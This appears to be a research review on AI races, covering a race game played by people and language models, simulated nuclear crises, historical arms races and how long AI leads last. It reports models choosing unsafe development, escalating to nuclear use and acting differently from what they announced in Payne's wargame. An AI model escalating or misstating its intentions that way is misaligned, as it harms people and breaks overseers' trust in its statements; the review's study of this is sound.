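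The researchers added the 10% group later because the first results did not match their model. Players in this group were unsafe 64% of the time, a small but statistically significant difference from each of the other groups in direct comparisons. The groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of the players in the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in unsafe play is no longer significant once nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk are taken into account.

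The evolutionary theory predicts much sharper changes. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed its predictions for this game:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices by people after round one |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 99% | 64% |
| **60%** | 98% | 56% |
| **90%** | 2% | 56% |

People in this game were less reckless than the theory predicts when the risk was low, and far more reckless when it was high. Fernández Domingos and Han get closer to the human results by letting the simulated players experiment more often and pay less attention to who is earning most. They chose those settings after seeing the data, so the better fit does not confirm the theory.

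### Copying a rival and falling behind

After the experiment refuted both predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people from the second round onwards. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. The estimated coefficient is about 0.6, so the odds nearly doubled. Someone who would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time would choose it about 65% of the time.

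This is the study's strongest finding, but it depends on the method. In the model the researchers planned in advance, the coefficient is only 0.28 and narrowly misses statistical significance. That model allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game. Part of the apparent reaction to a rival may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate is that leaders were slightly more likely to choose unsafely again.

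The rules also gave trailing players a reason to be unsafe. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose earned 1.4 units more per round by being unsafe. A real company that falls behind has no such protection, and its unsafe system can harm others even if it never catches up.

The experiment cannot show that competition makes people reckless, because every player had a competitor. Testing this would require a second group who faced the same choices and risks alone. In earlier experiments on contests in general, which Fernández Domingos and Han cite, people often took more risks when their chance of winning was low or when more of the reward went to the winner, although the effect depended on the details of the contest.

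The study also doesn't show how people treat a shared catastrophe. In the experiment, a reckless winner lost only their own earnings, while in most of the models of AI races the loser suffers too. Players might be more careful when others would also be harmed, or less careful because others would share the harm. Players also stood to lose no more than a few pounds.

### Language models in the same race

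In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, a team that again included Fernández Domingos and Han, had AI models play the two-player game. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each against a copy of itself, and recorded 60 players' games per model. The unsafe share of choices over the first five rounds was:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
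| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Three Gemini Flash models** | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average but plays differently from people. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns, the human games covered all eleven, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none of them. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33% unsafe decisions, but it was unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Under the payoffs above, that is a sensible policy against a copy of itself.

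Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was very cautious and others that the executive was very willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the most daring raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitudes to risk, measured before the game, had almost no connection with how they played. A model's behaviour in such a race may therefore depend largely on how its user describes the task.

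Some models also played races with three, four or five companies. Han's theory predicts more unsafe work as companies are added, but neither of the two OpenAI models in this test followed that pattern. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the test does not isolate the effect of more competitors.

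In these larger races, being behind seemed at first to make GPT-5-nano take more risks. With no description of the executive, it was unsafe in 33% of decisions when it was last and in 20% when it led. With the most daring descriptions, it was unsafe less often when it was last (50%) than when it led (63%). Pham and colleagues suspect that the rules of the game caused this reversal, since unsafe choices move a player faster and so make it more likely to be in front. The same problem makes it hard to tell from the human data how being ahead or behind affects a player's next choice.

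Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game. They put 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and could always look up the payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race from past moves only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time.

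The model's choices also changed when the researchers gave it different information or wording for the same game. Giving it the correct arithmetic for the current round raised its unsafe choices from 52% to 61%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. In another test, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the story of the race in different ways. Six of the stories changed the model's choices when P stood for safe, but none did when Q stood for safe.

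This check does not prove that the seven newer models misunderstood the race, but nobody has shown that they understood it. Until someone does, the percentages show only how each model responds to this particular prompt, not whether it accepts danger in order to win. Claude Opus 5's sharp response to the level of risk suggests that it took at least that rule into account. A model that is unsafe 80% of the time might be racing, or it might be ignoring the setback.

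### Simulated nuclear crises

Players in these races could cut precautions but not attack each other. Other researchers have put language models in charge of states in a military crisis. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, according to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Developers have since replaced the models of that period several times.

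Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, used three more recent language models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. In each game, the models led two rival nuclear powers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces and a leader who readily took risks. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

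Payne recorded how far each model escalated and who won:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games in which it went at least as far as using tactical nuclear weapons** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Games in which it went at least as far as threatening a strategic nuclear strike** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **Games in which its actions reached all-out nuclear war** | 0% | 7% | 14% |
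| **Wins against other models, no deadline** | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| **Wins against other models, with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

The effect of deadlines is the result most relevant to racing. Nine games had no deadline, only a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models knew that the position at a certain turn, such as the twelfth or twentieth, would be final. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game it was restrained for 18 turns, which led its opponent to expect restraint, and then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out.

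GPT-5.2's change under deadlines resembles the reasoning of a declining state in Powell's theory, which fights because waiting will leave it permanently worse off. A government that believed its rival was months away from a decisive advantage in AI would face a similar deadline. But the deadlines in the experiment were tied to particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, and Payne acknowledges that their effect therefore can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the story. A cleaner test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

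Much of the all-out nuclear war also resulted from the simulation's design. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised attack, and the opponent could not tell. This happened both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war. Its own choices in those games were a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, so the accidents made an already grave situation worse. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

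The models often did not do what they had announced. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but in nuclear confrontations it usually went further than it had said. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time. Treaties between systems like these would be hard to trust based only on the systems' statements.

No people played Payne's game, so we cannot tell whether human leaders would have been more careful under the same rules. The models also acted as heads of government, while defence ministries are mostly exploring AI as an aid to human judgement.

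### People in wargames and policy games

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with language models simulating such teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts' and models' responses broadly agreed, but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies. Payne interprets those differences as greater aggression by the models.

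The simulated teams also did not reflect the people they represented. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models did. In the race game, by contrast, a description of one executive could greatly change a model's behaviour. The studies used different models and tasks, so results from one simulation may not apply to another. Researchers who use language models in place of human players could therefore underestimate how much the outcome depends on who is in charge.

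In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, people make the decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe games in which trailing states started conflicts. The two-player race could not reveal this danger because its players had no way to attack. But people are probably more willing to start a war in a game, where no real city is at risk.

The designers of a policy game also have to decide in advance what advanced AI can do. If they let the leading state gain a decisive advantage, the other players have good reason to panic. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would prevent such an advantage, and games that assume otherwise cannot refute him. These games can still show how people react once they believe a rival is about to win everything.

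## Past races in weapons and in science

The players in these games risked a few pounds at most, while governments in past arms races risked their cities. Political scientists have lists of disputes between governments going back to 1816.

### Whether arms races come before wars

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) compares serious disputes between major powers that followed an arms race with those that did not, using a list of 99. Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending, worked out how fast it was growing before the dispute, and multiplied the two growth rates together, counting a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed a race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races are at least an early warning of war and may well help to cause it.

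Critics objected to two of Wallace's choices. He multiplied the two states' growth rates, which can make one state's build-up look like a race. If one power's spending grows by 30% a year and the other's by 3%, the product is the same as if both grew by about 9.5%. He also counted each pair of opponents in a world war separately, so most of the wars he counted as following races came from the two world wars.

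Diehl (1983), in a reply also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, changed the index and the coding and examined serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, and the pattern almost vanished. Only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and about three quarters of the wars had no build-up before them. The second figure does not rule out an effect, because about 85% of all the disputes had no build-up before them, so most wars would have lacked one even if build-ups made war somewhat more likely.

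In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tested the competing measures of arms races on the different lists of disputes. She found a link between races and war in every combination, and leaving out the disputed world-war pairs made little difference. She also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had counted as ending peacefully were between countries that went to war within five years. The table includes one of her tests, which uses Diehl's measure of a race.

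| Study | Disputes between major powers | Became wars after a race | Became wars without a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| **Diehl** | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| **Sample** | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In Sample's first group, 14 of the 53 disputes became wars. If races and wars were unrelated, about 6 would have, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. Even so, about three quarters of the disputes that followed a race did not lead to war.

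The link between mutual build-ups and war also depends on the period and who is arming. In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), Sample added disputes involving minor states. Mutual build-ups made war more likely between two major states or two minor ones, but not between a major and a minor state. Territorial disputes were much more likely to escalate than others in almost all circumstances. After the Second World War, she found no pattern of escalation among major states. Nuclear deterrence is an obvious explanation, but the period differs from earlier ones in other ways too.

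### Whether hostility causes both

These studies all look only at disputes that occurred, so they leave out any that an arms race prevented. Suppose that without races, 100 disputes lead to 10 wars. With races, fear might prevent all but the 20 most serious disputes, and 5 of those might become wars. The share of disputes that become wars would rise from 10% to 25%, even though racing had halved the number of wars.

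Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore looked for races without first looking for disputes. They studied strategic rivals, pairs of states whose leaders regard each other as enemies, from 1816 to 1993. Their list, which the data package peacesciencer reproduces, contains 71 arms races. Rivals were more likely to have disputes and to go to war when they were racing. This is evidence against the idea that arming generally deters an enemy.

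This is weaker evidence that the races caused the wars. States buy weapons when they expect to fight, so growing hostility could cause both the races and the wars. Gibler and colleagues reduce this problem by studying only rivals and by modelling the start of a dispute separately from its escalation. But some rivalries last a century, and hostility rises and falls within them. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, had already called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. According to a review by Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, later work by Sample found a link for the period before 1946, even after allowing for rivalry.

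The same review describes a race that nearly caused a war. After the Greek navy defeated the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman Empire ordered two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later. Prime Minister Eleftherios Venizelos and the staff officer Ioannis Metaxas seriously considered attacking before the Ottoman ships were ready, as the theory of preventive war would predict. Then the First World War began, and Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own fleet. Nioutsikos and colleagues point out that spending figures would miss the most important part of this story, which is what Greek leaders were planning.

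Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) are more optimistic about arming. In *Military Spending and War*, they use data on 161 countries over 75 years and find that higher military spending has no short-run effect on the likelihood of conflict. A 12% increase, about the typical yearly change, is associated with a 2% lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. Countries were in conflict in 26% of the years studied, so this is a fall of about half a percentage point. The same increase is associated with 1.8% more battle deaths a year when wars happen.

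This is more compatible with the earlier studies than it seems. Benmelech and Monteiro measure spending, which may rise even without a rival, and most of the conflicts in their data are civil wars. Their figures also begin after 1945, when Sample no longer finds escalation among major states. For direct conflict between pairs of states, Benmelech and Monteiro find no significant effect in either direction.

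An AI race might hardly appear in statistics like these, because companies pay for much of the development and a software update can change an army's abilities without changing its budget. The record suggests that disputes were more likely to become wars when the rivals were racing, at least before nuclear weapons. It does not show how much safer a government would be if it stopped racing while the hostility remained.

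### Racing a rival that had stopped

The American atomic bomb project began as a race against Germany. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier and the German army took up uranium research that autumn.

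Early in 1942, German army officials judged that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they gave up control of the research. In June, the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who afterwards supported only modest work, mainly on a reactor. German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The United States, by contrast, set up the Manhattan Project in the summer of 1942 to build a bomb.

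By early 1944, British intelligence doubted that Germany had a large bomb programme, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not rely on that assessment. That November, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

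By then the project had other purposes. In May 1943, the committee overseeing it discussed using the first bomb against the Japanese fleet. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use it against Japan. The United States had also spent an enormous sum, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. Work continued at full speed after Germany surrendered, two months before the first test. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the bomb's design laboratory at Los Alamos because there was no German bomb to deter.

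In 1945 the British secretly recorded ten captured German scientists, including Heisenberg. The transcripts, released in 1992, show that the scientists reacted to the news of Hiroshima with disbelief and that Heisenberg's first attempts to explain the bomb contained serious errors. This casts doubt on a popular story from the 1950s that he and his colleagues withheld the bomb from Hitler for moral reasons. Historians still argue about how hard Heisenberg had tried to build one, but either way the United States had no close competitor for the last three years of its race.

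In Armstrong's model, a team with a lead this large could take full precautions and still win. But the Americans did not know they had such a lead, and when they learned of it, they had reasons to hurry that were unrelated to Germany. Evidence that a rival is far behind may therefore do little to slow a project that has taken on other purposes.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union encouraged the belief in a missile gap, the supposed Soviet lead that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss. In October 1957, it launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Nikita Khrushchev then boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958, the United States estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s.

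Khrushchev knew how few missiles of this kind he had. President Eisenhower suspected the number was small, because U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding any deployed. But the planes had not covered the whole country, and he did not want to reveal the flights. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 election. It is unclear whether he knew the gap was false, as people later claimed, because the intelligence agencies still disagreed that year and the Air Force gave much higher numbers than the others.

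American spy satellites returned their first pictures in August 1960. In February 1961, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that he saw no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. In September, a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The following month, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was well ahead.

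Kennedy had already sped up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes, and he did not cut them back when the gap disappeared. By 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In a speech that year, McNamara said the United States had insured itself against a large Soviet force because the Soviet Union could have built one. He admitted that the American force was larger than it needed to be, and that the Soviet build-up then under way was partly a reaction to it. The Air Force had also wanted many more missiles, so the final number was partly a domestic compromise.

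The missile race existed mostly in American estimates at first, but those estimates helped to start a real one. Secrecy was only part of the cause. By late 1961 the White House could see that it was ahead, but it planned for what the Soviet Union might build in the years it takes to produce a new missile. Governments that can count each other's AI chips may likewise plan for what those chips could be used for next.

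### A missile hurried to the launch pad

While Americans worried about Soviet missiles, Soviet engineers were trying to build one that was practical to deploy. Their first intercontinental missile took hours to prepare and needed a huge launch site. The new R-16 would be much easier to use, and its backers wanted a test flight before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November 1960.

On 23 October, with the R-16 fuelled on its pad at Baikonur, technicians discovered a leak and electrical faults. The safe course was to drain the missile before repairing it, which would have meant a long delay. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet rocket forces, let the repairs go ahead with the fuel still on board and sat close to the pad. The next evening, a stray electrical command started the second-stage engine, whose flame burned through the full tanks below. At least 74 people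 died, including Nedelin, and some counts are much higher.

The official inquiry found a flaw in the control system. It also criticised the test leaders for overconfidence and hasty decisions. The Soviet press reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the public did not learn the truth until 1989.

The accident is clear evidence that haste can make a weapons programme less safe, though some of the haste was to meet a ceremonial date rather than to compete with the Americans. The haste also saved no time, as the R-16 did not fly successfully until February 1961. Unlike a shared catastrophe, the accident harmed only the side that took the risk, so the Soviet Union had a strong reason to learn from it.

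### Perimeter and the fear of a first strike

Soviet leaders later faced a different time pressure, because American submarines could fire missiles from so close to Moscow that the leaders there might die before they could order retaliation. In 1974, engineers began work on Perimeter, the "dead hand" system for launching a nuclear strike after such an attack. They tested the complete system in November 1984, and it entered service in early 1985.

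Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems, later described how it worked. In a crisis, leaders could switch the system on and give permission in advance. If a small crew in a deep bunker then lost contact with the leadership, and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the crew would launch command rockets. These would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles.

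According to Yarynich, Soviet planners considered making Perimeter fully automatic but rejected the idea, leaving the final decision to the officers in the bunker. Popular accounts still describe it as a computer that can destroy the world by itself. Some other Russian accounts mention an automatic mode, but outsiders cannot check this. Work on Perimeter began nine years before American Pershing II missiles reached West Germany in 1983, although it is often described as a response to those missiles and to Ronald Reagan.

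Fear of losing the ability to retaliate therefore led a government to automate part of its nuclear command. It is harder to say whether this made war more likely. Yarynich thought that it made leaders calmer, because someone who received an uncertain warning could switch on Perimeter and wait instead of firing at once. But a communications failure during a crisis could have left a few junior officers to decide whether to launch nuclear missiles. The system also could not deter an American attack, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, described it publicly only in 1993.

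Perimeter suggests that automation in military AI would not always rush decisions. A system that survives an attack can give its owner more time to decide, while one that recommends a quick response to a warning leaves less. Perimeter was never tested in a war, however, so its long service does not show that the design was safe.

### A race that researchers could measure

Nobody can observe how carefully people in a weapons programme would have worked without a rival. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) comes closer to such a comparison by studying biologists who compete to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, which assigns each one objective measures of quality.

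Hill and Stein begin by modeling when a scientist should stop improving a result and publish it. Suppose another month of work would make a protein structure 5% more valuable, but being beaten to publication would take away 20% of its value to the scientist. If the chance of being beaten that month is 10%, the expected loss is 2%, and the scientist should keep working. If the chance is 40%, the expected loss is 8%, and the scientist should publish now. Important proteins attract more teams, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work the most.

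The data fit this prediction. Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each structure before anyone had solved it to estimate how important it was likely to be. Structures with more potential drew more competing teams, were completed faster and had lower-quality results.

Important proteins might be harder to study well. To check this, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. The links between potential, speed and quality were weaker for these scientists. If difficulty were the whole explanation, their work should have suffered just as much. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide, but it is much stronger evidence of racing than comparing important and unimportant proteins alone. The newsletter What's New Under the Sun concludes that rushed work is avoidable if researchers'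 incentives change.

The advantage of winning these races is also fairly small. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein compared teams that narrowly won with teams that narrowly lost. Winners got more attention, but losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. A contest can therefore make people cut corners even when it is far from winner-takes-all.

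When a protein structure is poorly solved, later teams can collect better data and redo it. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the data bank opened in 1971. That is expensive, but the errors were in a public archive where other scientists could find and correct them.

### From proteins to AI

An AI company deciding whether to test for another month faces much the same choice as the biologists, who cut quality even though anyone could look up measures of it. Customers can't see the safety of an AI system as easily, which could tempt a company to cut more.

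Two differences, however, could make AI developers more careful than scientists. A company has to pay for some of the harm its product does, whereas a scientist loses little when others build on a poor structure. The possibility of an irreversible disaster might also frighten developers into taking more care than they would if they could fix the fault later. We can't test this second effect with Hill and Stein's data, because every error in them was repairable.

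The study is therefore good evidence that competition can shorten testing, but weak evidence about how far developers would go if the stakes were much higher. The protein data suggest that racing wastes money and time when faults appear gradually and a company can correct them, but after a loss of control over an AI system, there might be no later team to make the repairs.

### Races with no survivors

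No history can include a race that caused human extinction, because nobody would have survived to write it. Suppose that ten past races had each carried a 10% risk of extinction. Humanity would have had a 35% chance of surviving all ten, and the survivors would see the same record as if the risk had been zero. Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their own survival, but a clean record is clearly weaker evidence of safety here than it would be for a series of bridges.

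This bias is a smaller problem for disasters that leave witnesses, such as world wars, the explosion at Baikonur and careless science. Historians can study these, apart from whatever governments still hide. The bias matters more for Sample's finding that races between major states stopped leading to war after 1945, because an all-out nuclear war would probably have left survivors but might have left no political scientists to record it.

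Near misses and calculations made in advance can partly fill the gap. In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found that this was extremely unlikely, and others repeated the analysis before the first test. The Manhattan Project could check for this catastrophe without slowing down because the physicists knew the relevant laws well enough to calculate the risk. AI developers have no comparable equation for loss of control and must rely largely on tests, which take time, and racing leaves less time for them.

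## Whether the first mover keeps its lead

A developer that cuts its tests short gains more the longer it then stays ahead. Researchers can measure how long such leads last for AI models released since 2023.

### How long a model stays in front

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from more than 50 tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top position, and the median stay was about seven weeks. Of these models, OpenAI's o1 stayed longest, at 98 days.

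A company can hold the lead for longer than any one of its models. In December 2024, o1 took the lead from o1-mini, another OpenAI model, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the lead passed from one lab to another. The resulting 13 periods in the lead averaged roughly three and a half months as of late 2026.

Some of these changes were tiny. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0, which is well within the margin of error. Epoch counts any increase as a change at the top, and several leads would be somewhat longer if it counted only clear increases.

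At this rate, if a company held a model back for six months of testing, three or four others would take the top position in the meantime. But if it had rushed, it would probably have kept that position for only a few weeks.

### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. The recent lag is four months if an open model counts as caught up once its closed rival is no longer clearly better, and six months if the open model must score higher. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs do not always release their best systems.

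Every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months then, and by seven on average. Later estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, puts the gap at six and a half months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be eight months behind and thought the gap was growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also from late 2026, forecasts a gap of up to nine months.

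All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead, because American labs often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese labs seem to release theirs quickly.

Stanford University's AI Index describes a much closer race, with a difference in performance of only 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But a small difference in scores can represent months of progress. If the best score on Epoch's index rises by 16 points a year, a model that is seven months behind is about nine points short, which is less than 6% of GPT-5.5 Pro's score.

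Even the gap in months depends on how it is measured. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May 2026, between two earlier American leaders, GPT-5 Pro (150.5) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.4). The Chinese model was six months behind if measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, and more than seven if measured from that of GPT-5 Pro. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's models and compare the two lines. This avoids having to choose which model to measure from, but it can hide a sudden advance.

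### How followers keep up

American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs. The think tank IFP, whose work ChinaTalk reports, calculates that this should put the American labs 13 months ahead. It estimates that Chinese labs recover about half of that lead through distillation. Toner (2026) described distillation to the US Senate as prompting one model to produce training data for another. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI's campaign targeting Anthropic's Claude models involved 3.4 million exchanges, and MiniMax's involved 13 million.

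IFP's estimate depends on scarce evidence, and some researchers think distillation matters less than it suggests. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, writes that distillation mostly supplies the data a lab uses to start refining a model, and that the large gains come later, when the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Chinese experts could also write the starting data themselves, though that would be slower and more expensive.

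New defences against distillation may soon help to settle this. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that its defences reduced the data taken by distillers by 90% to 99%. If distillation accounts for half of the lead that IFP expected, the Chinese lag should grow towards 13 months, unless distillers find a way around the defences. If Beren is right, the lag should change little. Tighter American chip controls will make the result harder to interpret, because they could also slow Chinese labs.

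Followers can also read published research, hire people from the leading labs or buy training material that has become cheaper. None of these seems to be enough on its own to catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that even a lab that instantly understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep advancing meanwhile. Researchers also move less than one might expect. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

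Theft could remove a lead much faster. A country that stole a model's weights would have the finished model, but it would still need enough chips to run it widely and to develop a successor.

Copying alone can keep a follower close to the leader but can't put it ahead, and it works badly on models the leader hasn't released. ChinaTalk therefore argues that if American labs tested each new model for six extra months before releasing it, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the true gap might hardly change. Slowing research, rather than delaying release, would shorten the American lead, though the loss may be smaller than it seems. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each halving of that advantage would shorten the lead by a little over three months.

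### Customers and revenue

A small technical lead can accompany a large commercial one. China's six leading AI companies are about half a year behind in capability, but 80,000 Hours estimates that together they earn only a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. One reason is that most of them give their best models away.

OpenAI's ChatGPT, the early leader among consumers, has kept a large but shrinking share of the market. Released in November 2022, it had 46.4% of the global market for AI assistants in late May 2026, compared with 27.7% for Google's Gemini and 10.3% for Anthropic's Claude. The website corsummit (2026), a weak source, reports these figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower and adds that ChatGPT's share had never before fallen below half.

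Economists measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and the three assistants alone score about 3,000. A few companies dominate, but their ranking can still change.

Business customers can switch quickly when the saving is large. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek report, describes Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that runs other companies' routine work with AI. Polsia moved most of that work to a MiniMax model and cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000. The founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem.

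Businessweek also had seven models build the same website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, but building one cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. For ordinary tasks like this, customers have little reason to pay for the leading model. A lead has commercial value mainly for work that cheaper models cannot yet do, and followers can do that work a few months later.

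In the model by Choi and colleagues, companies release untested systems when releasing early wins them a large enough share of the later market. Polsia's move suggests that this share may be modest for businesses that buy AI by the task. Consumers may be harder to win over once they are used to one assistant and it holds their history. A company that has built a model deeply into its software may also find it expensive to switch, and one start-up's experience can't show how common that is.

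### When AI speeds up AI research

The strongest argument that future leads will last longer than past ones is that AI may take over the work of improving AI. A lab can use its best model to develop the next one before any rival has seen it. If the better model makes research faster, each improvement helps the lab reach the next one sooner. Rivals cannot distil a model that the lab hasn't released, and a lab with more chips can run more copies of its automated researchers.

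Faster progress would also make a lead of the same length more valuable. If capability doubles every *T* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's system 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as its rival's. Capability could be measured by the length of task that a system can complete, which Globaia's figures suggest doubles every four months. At that rate, a four-month lead makes the leader's system twice as capable. If capability doubled every month, the same lead would make it 16 times as capable.

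| Time for capability to double | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| **8 months** | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| **4 months** | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| **2 months** | 4 times | 11 times |
| **1 month** | 16 times | 128 times |

The calculation assumes a constant speed. In a self-sustaining acceleration, each doubling would take less time than the last because the systems had improved. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. When the leader completes its first doubling, a rival that follows the same path four months later is behind by a factor of 2. When the leader completes its tenth, after about 18 months, the rival is behind by a factor of 26.

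But this rival still reaches each level four months after the leader. To gain a lasting advantage, the leader would have to use those months to do something the rival could not undo, such as disabling the rival's computers or, if nuclear deterrence no longer worked, disarming it. The lead in months would grow only if the rival could not follow the same path, perhaps because it had fewer chips or because its earlier progress had depended on copying.

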